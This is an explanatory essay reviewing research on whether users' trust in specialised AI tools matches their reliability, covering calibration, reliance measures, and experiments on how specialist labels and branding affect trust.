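# Does Trust in Specialised AI Tools Match Their Reliability?

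## What would it mean for trust in an AI tool to track its reliability?

A specialised AI tool, sometimes called a narrow AI tool, is a product that a company or institution offers for one field or task. Examples include an assistant that answers doctors' questions, a service for researching case law, and a program that estimates which hospital patients are developing sepsis. A general model, such as GPT, Gemini or Claude, has no such restriction, and people use it for everything from tax questions to poetry. The two often compete for the same work. For example, a doctor can use either to check a drug interaction.

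A doctor may well be right to trust an AI tool made for doctors more than a general-purpose one. But users can seldom test a tool before they depend on it, so they base their trust on other things, such as a colleague's recommendation, a few answers that looked right, or the product's name. Trust formed this way may or may not match how good the tool is. There are also several senses in which trust can match reliability, and users can do well on one while doing badly on another.

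### What sits behind the word "specialised"

Three different kinds of product are called specialised AI tools. A *purpose-built model* is one that its developers trained for a single job, like a sepsis predictor trained on hospital records. An *adapted general model* is GPT or a similar system to which a company has added instructions for the field. The company usually also adds retrieval, which fetches documents from a chosen collection and gives them to the model to base its answers on. A *rebranded general model* is a system that people can already use elsewhere, with a new name, logo or interface.

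Hannig, Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, listed what an organisation can change when it rents a model from a cloud provider. New standing instructions, further training on the organisation's own data and added knowledge of the field can change the model's answers. The paper cites an anatomy chatbot whose factual accuracy rose once it had a tailored collection to draw on. Other changes, such as putting the corporate colours on the interface, do not affect the answers. The paper's own case was a German university that offered its members a rented model under the university's logo. Hannig and colleagues argue that users may take such visible changes as evidence of what a system can do, even when the changes do not affect how it works. The distinction between the two kinds of change is not perfectly sharp. An organisation can also lower a model's temperature, a setting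 for how much chance enters its choice of words, and this may reduce hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements presented as fact.

These differences affect what a user can learn from a brand. The name of a purpose-built model at least identifies a separate system with its own record, although the user still has to find out what that record is. The name of an adapted model refers to a document collection and a set of instructions, which might help a lot or a little, or do harm if the system retrieves the wrong documents. A user can learn nothing about accuracy from the name of a merely rebranded model, which deserves the same trust as the underlying model. The three can look identical to the user. A logo is a cue, meaning anything a user takes as a sign of quality, and a cue is useful only to the extent that it correlates with quality.

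### Trust, reliance and reliability

Trust is a user's belief that a tool will perform well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is how often users accept the tool's output or act on it. Reliability is how consistently the tool gives correct results on the work people actually use it for.

Lee and See set out the standard account of how these fit together in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on how people work with autopilots, factory controllers and other machinery. They treat trust as an attitude that rests on beliefs about the automation and affects behaviour by shaping intentions. Trust therefore guides reliance but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust a machine fully and still leave it off because time is short or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

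Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and it leads to misuse. Their example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. When trust falls short of the automation's capabilities, which Lee and See call distrust and later writers call undertrust, people forgo useful automation, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automated controllers.

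Lee and See add two ideas that bear on specialised tools. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes better automation from worse. Someone who rates their trust in every AI product at six out of seven has poor resolution, even if six is the right score for one of them. *Specificity* is how far a person's trust depends on the particular function and moment rather than on the system as a whole. A doctor whose trust is specific might rely on an assistant for drug doses but not for rashes in small children, and would reassess both judgments after the company changed the underlying model.

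They also separate three things trust can rest on: performance (what the automation has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers made it). Hannig and colleagues, for example, expected the university logo to raise trust through purpose and process, since people are likely to see a university as a well-meaning provider with little to sell. That inference may be sound, but it is not about whether the next answer is right. General questions about trust in a system will tend to mix trust in the provider with trust in the answers.

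People may rely heavily on a source they don't trust, or rely little on one they do. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students expressed low trust in AI but relied on it heavily because it was always available and they could ask it questions without risking embarrassment. They expressed high trust in human experts but relied on them little. This evidence is qualitative and comes from students, but it shows that frequent use does not prove high trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures of reliance. The "switch fraction" is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's, and the "weight of advice" is how far they shift towards the AI's answer on a continuous scale. Neither measure shows whether the reliance was wise, because both rise even when someone switches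 from a right answer to a wrong one.

### Accuracy on one try is not reliability

People often judge a tool by a handful of tries or by a published average score, and either can mislead. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions and put each question to 18 models six times. The questions were all meant to be easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers also worked out how often a model would get everything right across four tries at each of the four versions, sixteen tries in all. On that measure, the same five models averaged 86%.

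If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were random, it would get all sixteen right only about 61% of the time. The real figure is much higher because errors cluster. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every run, and the other half from questions it got wrong on only some runs.

Consistent and intermittent failures pose different problems for a user. People can learn to avoid a question that the tool always gets wrong. Intermittent failures are harder to learn to avoid, because a user who tries the tool once and sees a right answer may conclude that it can do the job. Success on one version of a question is a poor guide to the next version. When one of the top 12 models failed anywhere in a set, it usually failed on exactly one of the four versions. Small gaps in accuracy also widen when every try has to be right.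 Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 on this stricter measure, so a buyer who compared only single-try scores would think the two much closer than they are for work that allows no errors.

These results don't give an everyday error rate, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during the writing. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, which presumably matter more for reading scans than for searching case law. Individual human testers also made mistakes, getting 91% of the original questions right, and Kelly and colleagues did not test whether the same people would be right every time.

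In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) approach the same gap from safety engineering. They split reliability into consistency across runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether a system's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how bad the failures are). They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They score the consistency of outcomes as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of the time a system succeeds at a task. The score is 0 for a system that succeeds half the time and 1 for a system that either always succeeds or always fails, so a user needs results that are correct as well as consistent.

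Rabanser and colleagues also point out that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its own range. This is probably the strongest argument for specialised tools. Such a tool might do far less than a general model and still be the safer choice for the work it covers. Knowing whether this is true of a particular tool requires evidence about that tool.

### Three senses of "tracking"

Trust might track reliability in any of three senses. Users might *rank* tools correctly, trusting the more reliable one more. They might trust each tool *to the right degree*. Or they might be able to *tell a tool's right answers from its wrong ones*. An invented example shows how one of these can be true without the others.

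Suppose a specialised tool and a general model answer the same 100 questions. The specialised tool gets 85 right, and users accept 95 of its answers, including 13 wrong ones. The general model gets 90 right, and users accept 80 of its answers, including 4 wrong ones.

| | Specialised tool | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that users accept | 82 | 76 |
| Right answers that users reject | 3 | 14 |
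| Wrong answers that users accept | 13 | 4 |
| Wrong answers that users reject | 2 | 6 |

On ranking, the users have it backwards. The general model is right on five more questions, and they accept fifteen fewer of its answers.

On degree, users accept ten more of the specialised tool's 100 answers than are correct, and ten fewer of the general model's. Calling these gaps overtrust and undertrust is fine as a first reading, but calibration concerns users' beliefs, which acceptance doesn't measure directly. Someone who correctly believes that a tool is right 85% of the time, but cannot tell which answers are wrong and has no better source, should accept all 100. To put trust on the same scale as reliability, a researcher would have to ask users how many of the 100 answers they think were right, which most questionnaires don't do. An average of 5.8 on a seven-point scale can't be called too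 high or too low for a tool that is right 85% of the time. It can only be compared with another tool's average. A good deal of questionnaire evidence can therefore show whether users trust the more reliable tool more, but not whether they trust either tool by the right amount.

Users of the specialised tool do little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. They accept 96% of its right answers and 87% of its wrong ones. If they had accepted 95 answers at random, about 14 would have been wrong, instead of 13. They are far more discerning with the general model, accepting 84% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Real users can do as badly as these invented ones. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) describes an experiment in which community health workers in India used chatbots with different social framings. Under one framing, the workers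 accepted correct and incorrect answers at nearly the same rate.

Some researchers build this last ability into the definition of good reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measures, calls reliance appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Under this definition, accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this fails to separate misjudging how often the AI is right from failing to tell in which cases it is right. Confusing the two produces contradictions. When people working with an AI score worse than the AI would alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet in several such experiments, most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests they relied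 on it too much.

Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability of going with the AI when its answer differs from the person's own, since otherwise there is no choice to make. They compare three expected scores. *R* is what an ideal decision-maker would get from the available information. *R*ᵐ is what that decision-maker would get if forced to follow the AI as often as the real person does. *B* is what the real person gets. The gap between *R* and *R*ᵐ is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little, and the gap between *R*ᵐ and *B* is the loss from relying on it in the wrong cases. To make results comparable across studies, they divide both losses by the most that combining human and AI could add over the better of the two alone.

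The idea carries over, roughly, to the example. Anyone who accepts 95 answers from a tool with 85 right ones must swallow at least ten wrong ones. So ten of the 13 accepted errors come from accepting too much, and three from accepting the wrong things, since the users threw out three right answers that could have taken their place. (This is harsher than Guo and colleagues would be. Their ideal decision-maker has only the information that the person has, and that may not be enough to sort the answers perfectly.)

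How much users should rely on a tool also depends on whether they have a better alternative to its answers. If users of the general model look up all 20 answers they reject and get them right, they finish with 96 correct answers, compared with 87 for users of the specialised tool, who look up only five. If users of the general model instead use their own judgement and get 12 of the 20 right, they finish with 88, fewer than the 90 they would have had by accepting every answer.

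### Separating accuracy from framing

Suppose a survey finds that doctors trust a specialised assistant more than a general model. The assistant may be better, or the doctors may just like its name. We cannot tell which from the survey, because the name and the product vary together.

An experiment can separate the effect of a tool's label on trust from the effect of its accuracy by varying the two independently. Half of the participants get a tool labelled as specialist and half get one labelled as general. Within each half, some get a version that is right on 90% of questions and others get one that is right on 70%. At each level of accuracy, the answers must be word-for-word the same under both labels. The experimenter then asks participants how many answers in 100 they think are right, and records separately how often they accept right answers and wrong ones. If each participant sees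 only one tool (a between-subjects design), few will guess that the experiment is testing the label. Letting each participant judge several tools (a within-subjects design) comes closer to a buyer's choice, but may prompt participants to look for the difference between the tools.

Here are some ways it could come out, with invented figures for the participants' average estimate out of 100.

| Pattern | Specialist label, 90% right | General label, 90% right | Specialist label, 70% right | General label, 70% right |
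|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only accuracy counts | 90 | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Only the label counts | 90 | 75 | 90 | 75 |
| Both count, separately | 95 | 85 | 75 | 65 |
| The label fades on a poor tool | 95 | 85 | 70 | 70 |
| The label shields a poor tool | 90 | 90 | 85 | 70 |
| The label backfires on a poor tool | 95 | 90 | 55 | 70 |

If only accuracy affects trust, any extra trust in specialised tools must come from better performance or from something other than the label. If only the label affects trust, users are not noticing performance, and a company would gain more trust by renaming its model than by improving it. If both affect trust independently, the label adds the same amount of trust whether or not the tool deserves it. A label whose effect fades is fairly harmless, since experience corrects the extra trust where correction is most needed. A label that protects a poor tool is more worrying,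 because people overlook or excuse errors that they would have held against a general model. If the label lowers trust, this suggests that the name raised expectations and that users lost trust in the tool when it didn't meet them.

The fading pattern has some support. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) varied a model's claimed accuracy rather than its label, as the design above would. In their first experiment, 1,994 people predicted the outcomes of 40 speed dates with a model's help. Some were told that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and others were given no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions. People given a higher figure trusted the model more and adopted its predictions more often. Halfway through, participants were told that the model had got 80% right so far,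 and the effect of the claim shrank. In a further experiment, the claim still had an effect after the model had scored 100%, but hardly any after it had scored 55%.

This is only partly reassuring, because participants learned the model's accuracy from a scoreboard, which a doctor or lawyer at work rarely has. Without one, a claim or a label might keep its influence for much longer.

In *Two Routes to Trust Calibration*, Kraus, Forster and colleagues (2019) gave 519 people information about an automated driving system, varying its stated reliability and its brand's reputation. Both influenced trust. Participants were only told how reliable the system was, so the study doesn't show how their trust would respond to a car that drives badly.

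*Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability* (Madhavan, 2005) came closer to the full design. Participants screened airline luggage with advice from a human or an automated aid, described as "expert" or "novice", and experienced whether the advice was accurate. When the "expert" automation made errors, their reliance on it dropped significantly relative to "expert" humans. The label seems to have contributed to the drop, but because the comparison is with humans, participants' expectations of machines may explain it better. Attributing the drop to the label would require evidence that reliance on "novice" automation falls less after the same errors.

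## Why might people expect a specialised tool to be better?

A product's name can affect trust before the user has seen an answer. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025), Schlicker, Baum and colleagues use their Trustworthiness Assessment Model to describe how this happens. Users can't directly observe how trustworthy a system is, so they infer it from cues. Their conclusion is the system's *perceived* trustworthiness, which may differ from its actual trustworthiness.

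*Trust in AI* (2024), a review, lists four conditions for trust to match reliability. A cue must be relevant, meaning that it carries information about how well the system performs, and it must be available to the user. The user must then detect it and interpret it correctly.

Suppose an assistant for checking drug interactions gets 8% of them wrong (an invented figure). The error rate is relevant to a doctor, but useless if the company keeps it private. If the company publishes it deep in a technical appendix, the doctor will probably never see it. A doctor who does find it may assume that the errors are spread evenly, when nearly all of them involve one class of drug. Placement alone can affect what users notice. Hannig and colleagues point out that ChatGPT had a permanent line under its text box warning of mistakes, while the university chatbot they studied had a warning only on its login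 page.

A specialist name is always available and almost impossible to miss, but its relevance is much less certain. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) warns designers about "prominent irrelevant trustworthiness cues", which shape people's trust without reflecting what a model can do, what its makers intend or how they built it. A specialist name might be one of these cues. The paper's model of trust doesn't explain why people would read such a name as a sign of accuracy, but researchers were studying that question long before chatbots.

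### The specialist television

People may expect a specialised tool to be better because they apply to machines a rule they learned from dealing with other people. Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, argue that people respond to computers and televisions socially, without noticing. They took published findings about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a machine, and ran the experiments again. In one study, 22 people took a lesson from a computer, which then displayed praise for its own teaching. Half of them evaluated the lesson on the same computer and half on another one across the room. Those who used the same computer gave higher ratings on 20 of 22 adjectives, as if to be polite. All the participants were experienced computer users, and all denied that they would ever do this.

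*Technology and Roles* (Nass, Reeves and Leshner, 1996) used this method to study expertise. According to Griffin's textbook chapter *The Media Equation*, every participant watched one tape of news stories and one of scenes from comedies such as *Cheers*. Half watched both tapes on a set labelled "News and Entertainment Television". The other half watched the news on a "News Television" and the comedies on a separate "Entertainment Television". Both groups saw the same tapes, but viewers of the specialist sets found the news more interesting, important, informative and disturbing, and the comedies more relaxing and somewhat funnier. They also rated the picture's clarity and colour higher.

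The Stanford University News Service explained the result in 1992 by saying that people regard "jacks of all trades" as less competent, and that the viewers had applied this social norm to the television sets. Nass and Moon, in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), describe the result as an example of premature cognitive commitment, in which someone accepts a category at the outset and doesn't question it later.

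In a review of *The Media Equation*, Dourish accepts the results but doubts that viewers were responding mindlessly. Dourish had recently arrived in the United States, and the experiment seemed to him to reveal more about American broadcasting than about how people respond to technology. He suggests that viewers may know something about how money and politics affect the news on different networks, and be using that knowledge. Reeves and Nass had themselves wondered whether viewers were thinking of specialist networks rather than specialist sets, and had run a second experiment that supported the idea. In *Switching channels*, Leshner, Reeves and Nass (1998) likewise found that people rated the same news stories more highly when they believed the stories came from a specialist news channel rather than a general one.

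The objection is reasonable for a rating like "informative", because viewers can't check the reporting and have some reason to judge it by its source. It is weak for the picture, since nothing about the way networks produce news would make the colours better, and viewers could see the picture for themselves. The label seems to have created a good impression that spread to qualities it had no bearing on.

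In another experiment Griffin describes, people took lessons from a computer. The researchers told some of them that they were working with the programmers and others that they were working with the computer. Those told they were working with the programmers rated the tutoring as less competent and less friendly. Reeves and Nass conclude that people normally treat the machine in front of them as the source, and think about whoever is behind it only when prompted. The comparison isn't clean, because the program also called itself "I" in one version and "this computer" in the other. If Reeves and Nass are right, a doctor using GPT under a medical name will tend to credit the product and seldom think about the model underneath.

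### Wine sites and shop assistants

An online shopping recommendation may come from a software agent, on a website, through a particular computer. Koh and Sundar (2010), in *Effects of specialization in computers, web sites, and web agents*, presented each of these three layers as either a specialist or a generalist to 124 people shopping for wine on a site built for the experiment. Specialisation at each layer affected trust and the time people took to decide. The layers also interacted, so the effect of a specialist agent, for example, depended on the other layers. The evidence for these interactions is weaker than for the main effects, because each of the eight combinations had only about 15 people.

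In a second experiment with 140 people, *Heuristic versus systematic processing of specialist versus generalist sources in online media* (2010), Koh and Sundar found that a specialist agent raised trust in the agent, the website and the product descriptions. As with the television picture, the benefit extended beyond what was labelled. The researchers were investigating whether people defer to a specialist source's authority rather than weigh the information. That would be a bigger problem than extra trust alone, because those who most needed to check the answers would be less inclined to do so.

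Later experiments tested the idea with animated shop assistants. In *Exploring the effects of specialist versus generalist embodied virtual agents*, Liew and Tan (2018) randomly assigned 132 undergraduates to an online store with either specialist assistants or a single generalist. Those who met the specialists perceived more expertise, found the information more credible, trusted the website more and had a stronger intention to buy. Tan and Liew (2020), in *Designing Embodied Virtual Agents as Product Specialists*, got similar results with 122 people. Only surface cues marked these assistants as specialists: they introduced themselves that way, and each covered a single product category.

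As Tan and Liew recognise, some of the apparent benefit of specialisation came from having more assistants. A store needs several specialists but only one generalist. Having several assistants gave shoppers a stronger sense of dealing with someone, which separately increased their trust in the website.

### Compensatory reasoning

Another explanation applies equally to ordinary products such as toothpaste, and doesn't depend on treating machines as people. Chernev (2007) argues in *Jack of All Trades or Master of One?* that shoppers expect the strengths and weaknesses of competing products to balance out. If one product offers two benefits and its rival offers only one, shoppers conclude that the first must be worse at each. Chernev calls this the zero-sum heuristic. It comes from a belief that markets are efficient, which leads shoppers to assume that a product with more benefits at the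 same price must have a weakness somewhere.

In the first experiment, 227 students rated laundry detergents, toothpastes, shaving creams, cold remedies and vitamins on a nine-point scale. For example, one toothpaste prevented cavities, another whitened teeth, and a third did both. Students saw either two of the three products or all three. The table shows average ratings on the first benefit (cavity prevention, for toothpaste) across all five kinds of product. It includes only students who had not been asked about prices first.

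| Products shown | Product specialised in the first benefit | All-in-one product |
|---|---|---|
| Both specialised products | 7.10 | – |
| First specialised product and all-in-one | 7.55 | 6.23 |
| Second specialised product and all-in-one | – | 7.24 |
| All three | 7.59 | 6.21 |

When students compared the two products side by side, they rated the specialised one well over a point higher, although they had no information suggesting that it was better. The comparison raised the specialised product's rating and lowered the all-in-one's. But it also lowered the specialised product's rating on the benefit it didn't advertise, from 3.58 to 2.77.

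The penalty appeared only when the all-in-one had a direct rival. When the only alternative specialised in something else, the all-in-one scored 7.24, slightly higher than the 7.10 the specialised product scored when no all-in-one was present. These data therefore show no advantage for specialisation without a direct comparison. The television experiment did find an advantage, even though no viewer saw both a specialist and a generalist set. The two effects are probably different, and a specialised AI tool could benefit from both.

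Price also mattered. Chernev asked about half of the students, chosen at random, to guess the products' relative prices before rating them. In about two thirds of these cases, they expected the all-in-one to cost the most. When all three products were shown together, its deficit on the first benefit in those cases was 0.54 points instead of 1.38. A higher price presumably made its extra benefits believable. These students formed their own expectations about price, so they may have differed from the others in other ways too. But Kellogg Insight (2008), the business school's summary of the research, reports that people stopped marking down the all-in-one when it actually cost more.

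If buyers reason about AI in this way, they should judge a general model least favourably when they compare it with a specialised tool at the same price, and the gap should shrink if the general model costs more. People who have considered only the specialised tool should show little of this effect, although most people evaluating an AI product now will have a general chatbot in mind for comparison.

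### The belief that machines are objective

People may also trust a tool because it is a machine. A computer doesn't get tired or angry and has no career to advance, so its answers can seem more objective than a person's. Communication researchers call this belief the machine heuristic. The belief is partly reasonable, since a program can apply the same rule to every case, but the rule may be bad or based on biased data.

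General models are machines too, so this belief could explain a preference for specialised tools only if those tools seem more machine-like. A sepsis predictor that displays a risk score might seem like an instrument, while a chatbot that apologises and makes jokes seems more like a person with opinions. A specialist label might also make a tool seem more objective. According to Dourish, viewers found the news on the specialist television more objective as well as more informative. High expectations of machines can also backfire, as they may have done with Madhavan's luggage screeners.

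### When is specialisation good evidence?

In ordinary life specialists are often better, and someone who ignored this would choose worse doctors and plumbers. But most of these experiments gave people identical material, or equally favourable descriptions, under different labels, so any response to the label will look like a mistake.

There are two good reasons to expect human specialists to be better in their own field. First, time is limited, and a cardiologist spends years on hearts that other people spend on skin or contract law. Second, a cardiologist has to train and pass examinations before using the title, which keeps most incompetent people from using it.

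How much a buyer can learn from the label "specialist" depends on how much more often good products carry it than bad ones. Imagine that half of the AI products offered to a hospital would beat the best general model at the hospital's work. If 90% of these better products are labelled specialist, and only 10% of the rest are, a product with the label has a 90% chance of being one of the better ones. If 60% of the rest have the label, the chance falls to 60%. If 90% of the rest have it, the chance is 50%, the same as for a product picked at random.

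The best argument for the heuristic is that specialising can improve a product, even software. A company that sells only a sepsis predictor can train it on the right records, test it on the kinds of patients it will be used on and restrict it to that task. If the predictor fails, the company has no other product to fall back on. A company with a general model has thousands of uses to worry about, and might never hear about the model's mistakes in one small branch of medicine. Chernev's shoppers also had some basis for expecting specialised products to be better. If a general product did everything as well for the same price, informed buyers would have little reason to pay for the specialised one, so its survival suggests that it has some advantage.

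This market argument depends on how well buyers can judge the tools. People can see whether a detergent removes a stain, but a hospital can't easily find out how many of an assistant's answers are wrong. If buyers choose specialised tools because they assume the tools are better, those tools will survive even if the assumption is false.

The case against expecting a specialised tool to be better is strongest when the tool is an adapted general model. A human expert gives up breadth to gain depth, but GPT keeps its breadth when a company adds medical documents and instructions to it. These additions can make its answers worse as well as better, so the tool may not do even as well as the same model without them. The model inside the product may also be older than the best general model a buyer could use instead.

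Suppose a company builds a specialised tool by adding documents and instructions to a general model, raising its accuracy from 80% to 86%. The next general model then scores 88% without them. Until the company moves its tool to the new model, the tool will be less accurate than the new model alone. If the additions still remove three in ten errors after the upgrade, the tool will reach about 92%. But they may contribute nothing if the new model already has the information in the documents. The product's name will stay the same throughout, so a doctor who compared the two tools a year ago can't tell from the name which is now more accurate.

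## Does a specialist label or an institution's brand raise trust by itself?

The television and shopping experiments suggest that a specialist name can raise trust without any improvement in the product. But the generalists in those experiments had no reputation, whereas a new medical chatbot has to compete with ChatGPT, which is already well known. The evidence on AI products is mixed. In a large experiment on health advice, presenting a chatbot as an "AI nurse" made its advice no more credible than ChatGPT's. At a German university, people who used both ChatGPT and the university's own chatbot trusted the university's more, although both ran on the same model by default.

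The two results may be compatible, because only the people at the university compared one system with another. That explanation is unproven, and the two chatbots differed in more than their branding.

### The AI nurse and ChatGPT

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis, and randomly assigned each participant one source of advice for all the conversations. Some participants read advice from Nurse Dobson, a licensed nurse answering through a patient portal. Others read advice from an "AI nurse", described as a generative AI custom-trained on medical data to simulate a health professional. The rest read advice from ChatGPT, described as able to provide information on many subjects, including health, but not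 purpose-built for clinical use.

In one conversation, a person who wanted to lower their cholesterol asked about eating eggs. In another, a person with chest discomfort wondered whether to go to the emergency room. Some participants read advice that fitted common sense, while others read advice that was accurate but surprising, such as treating the chest discomfort as acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. Another conversation, about freezing eggs to preserve fertility, came in neutral, conservative and liberal versions. Each version used the same wording for all three sources, so any difference between sources had to come from the label.

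| Average rating | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1–5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Whether the person should take it (1–4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1–7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Benevolence of the source (1–7) | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 |

The top two rows cover the cholesterol and chest conversations. ChatGPT scored slightly higher than the AI nurse on every measure, but chance could easily explain the differences. About 500 people rated each AI, so the estimates are still fairly precise. The published averages and standard errors give a rough 95% interval of −0.22 to +0.06 for the AI nurse's advantage in credibility. So if the specialist label helped at all, it probably added less than a tenth of a point to credibility on the five-point scale.

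Two other factors made much more difference. The human nurse scored 0.40 points higher than the AI nurse. Advice that fitted common sense scored 0.34 points higher than advice that didn't, and this gap grew to 0.48 in the chest conversation, where the stakes were highest. The researchers removed anyone who failed to identify where the advice came from, so participants can't simply have missed the label.

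Landrum and colleagues had expected the AI nurse's description to raise trust, and they suggest three reasons why it didn't. Each participant saw only one source, so they couldn't compare the AI nurse with ChatGPT. The AI nurse was also a new product, unlike the familiar ChatGPT. Finally, people may already assume that general models know a lot about most subjects, including health. If so, hearing that ChatGPT wasn't built for clinical use would do little to lower their trust in it.

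Testing a general chatbot that nobody has heard of would help show whether ChatGPT scored about as well as the AI nurse because people knew it or because they assume any general model is good at medicine. If familiarity was the reason, the AI nurse should beat the unknown chatbot. If people assume any general model is good at medicine, the unknown chatbot should score as well as ChatGPT did. The older experiments weakly favour familiarity, since specialist shopping assistants beat a generalist that shoppers had never encountered before.

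The word "nurse" may also have lowered trust in the product. Someone who reads "AI nurse" is likely to think of a real nurse and notice what the AI lacks, while the name "ChatGPT" doesn't prompt that comparison. A label like "clinical AI assistant" might earn more trust.

The label did make a difference among people sceptical of medicine. The researchers measured scepticism with four statements, such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". People who agreed more strongly tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18). Scepticism had no clear relationship with competence ratings of ChatGPT (−0.04) or the human nurse (−0.08). Landrum and colleagues suggest that the AI nurse appeals to sceptics because it seems to have medical expertise without belonging to the medical establishment. ChatGPT is just as independent, but nothing in its name or description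 suggests medical training.

Differences in scepticism account for only about 3% of the variation in the AI nurse's competence ratings. The finding was also exploratory, and Landrum says in *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) that it needs replication. If it holds up, the label raises ratings among sceptics but lowers them among the least sceptical people, since the AI nurse and ChatGPT had almost the same average. This could matter for safety because earlier research links this kind of scepticism to delaying or avoiding visits to a doctor, so the people drawn to the label may be the least likely to have a doctor catch the AI nurse's mistakes.

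### "Expert" and "trustworthy" AI

Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, compared a plain AI label with an expert one in three fields. They had GPT-4 write arguments about imaginary subjects, such as a stomach drug called Celunova, so that nobody would have an existing opinion. In the health dialogue, Diane shows Robert a post recommending the drug. The post's stated source varies by group: "AI-generated", an AI explicitly trained on medical data, an average UK citizen or a medical doctor. The 199 participants then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely Robert was to take the drug.

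| Source of the argument | Health | Finance | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55.8 | 49.8 | 54.6 |
| AI trained on data from the field | 57.3 | 55.0 | 61.7 |
| Average UK citizen | 71.2 | 62.7 | 66.5 |
| Human expert | 76.8 | 69.3 | 73.2 |

The expert AI scored higher than the plain AI in all three fields, but none of the differences was statistically significant. We can't conclude much from this, because each label had only about 50 people, and their ratings varied so widely that the experiment would often have missed a true difference of less than ten points. Human experts didn't score significantly higher than average citizens either. People presumably find a doctor more persuasive than a stranger about stomach drugs, so the experiment was probably not sensitive enough to detect the effects of expertise.

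In a pilot, people had rated the expert labels as significantly more reliable than the ordinary ones. Teigen and colleagues suspect that the dialogue weakened the labels' effect because another person was passing the argument on. Participants were also predicting what Robert would do, which may differ from what they would do themselves. Together with the pilot, the results suggest that people recognise a claim of expertise when asked about it directly, but may give it little weight when they have an argument to read.

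Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, measured changes in people's own opinions. They asked 1,601 Americans about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes, then showed them a message in favour of it and asked again. GPT-4o wrote every message, but some participants read that it came from an expert AI model, some read that it came from a human policy expert, and some saw no label.

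The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and the labels did not significantly change this effect or how accurate people thought the messages were. Compared with no label, the expert AI label changed the effect by an estimated 0.11 points (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). Of the people who saw the expert AI label, 94.6% believed that an AI was the author, so doubt about AI authorship does not explain the result.

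This is good evidence that the phrase "expert AI model" adds little to a written argument. It is weaker evidence about the word "expert" alone, because no group saw a plain AI label. "AI" could lower people's opinion of a message while "expert" raises it by the same amount, which would make the combined label seem to have no effect.

A company might instead put the claim of quality in the name. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people a definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", followed by three short stories about AI that helps with planning, parking and steering. The two groups' stories differed only in which label they used. People who read about trustworthy AI thought it would be easier to use and more benevolent than those who read about reliable AI did, but they didn't trust its abilities more, trust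 it more overall, or feel more confident about driving with it.

Two positive results out of 13 measures are weak evidence, especially as Dorsch and Deroy had predicted that "trustworthy" would lower ratings of benevolence. Without an unlabelled group, the experiment can't show whether both words raised trust equally or neither did. If the benevolence result is real, it concerns what Lee and See call purpose and has no bearing on whether the car will park safely.

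Whether people think they are hearing from a human or a machine often seems to matter more than what kind of machine it is. In Teigen and colleagues' health dialogue, even the average citizen scored 14 points higher than the AI with medical training. Medical Xpress' *Study shows people place little trust in medical advice* (2024) describes research at the University of Würzburg in which people trusted medical advice less if they suspected AI was involved. Gallegos and colleagues found no such effect, perhaps because their messages gave evidence that readers could judge for themselves.

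Research on placebo effects suggests one reason an additional label might do so little. *AI enhances our performance* (2023) reports that people who worked with a sham AI, a system that did nothing, still believed it was effective after using it, even when it had been described to them negatively. If the word "AI" creates high expectations by itself, adding "specialised" may not raise them much. This would fit Landrum and colleagues' suggestion that people already assume general models are competent.

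Descriptions can raise expectations. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports two online experiments on how people respond to descriptions of an AI that adapts to its user. In one, people expected more when they read that the system adapted to their errors or to signals from their bodies. Error rates did not change significantly in either experiment. People's reports that a specialised tool helps them are therefore poor evidence that it does, unless someone also measures their work.

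### The university's chatbot and ChatGPT

People in these experiments mostly read short texts about systems they would never use, whereas Hannig and colleagues surveyed people who had chosen their tools and used them for real work. Between March and May 2025, 526 students and employees of the German university answered the questionnaire, and 116 of them regularly used both the university's chatbot and ChatGPT.

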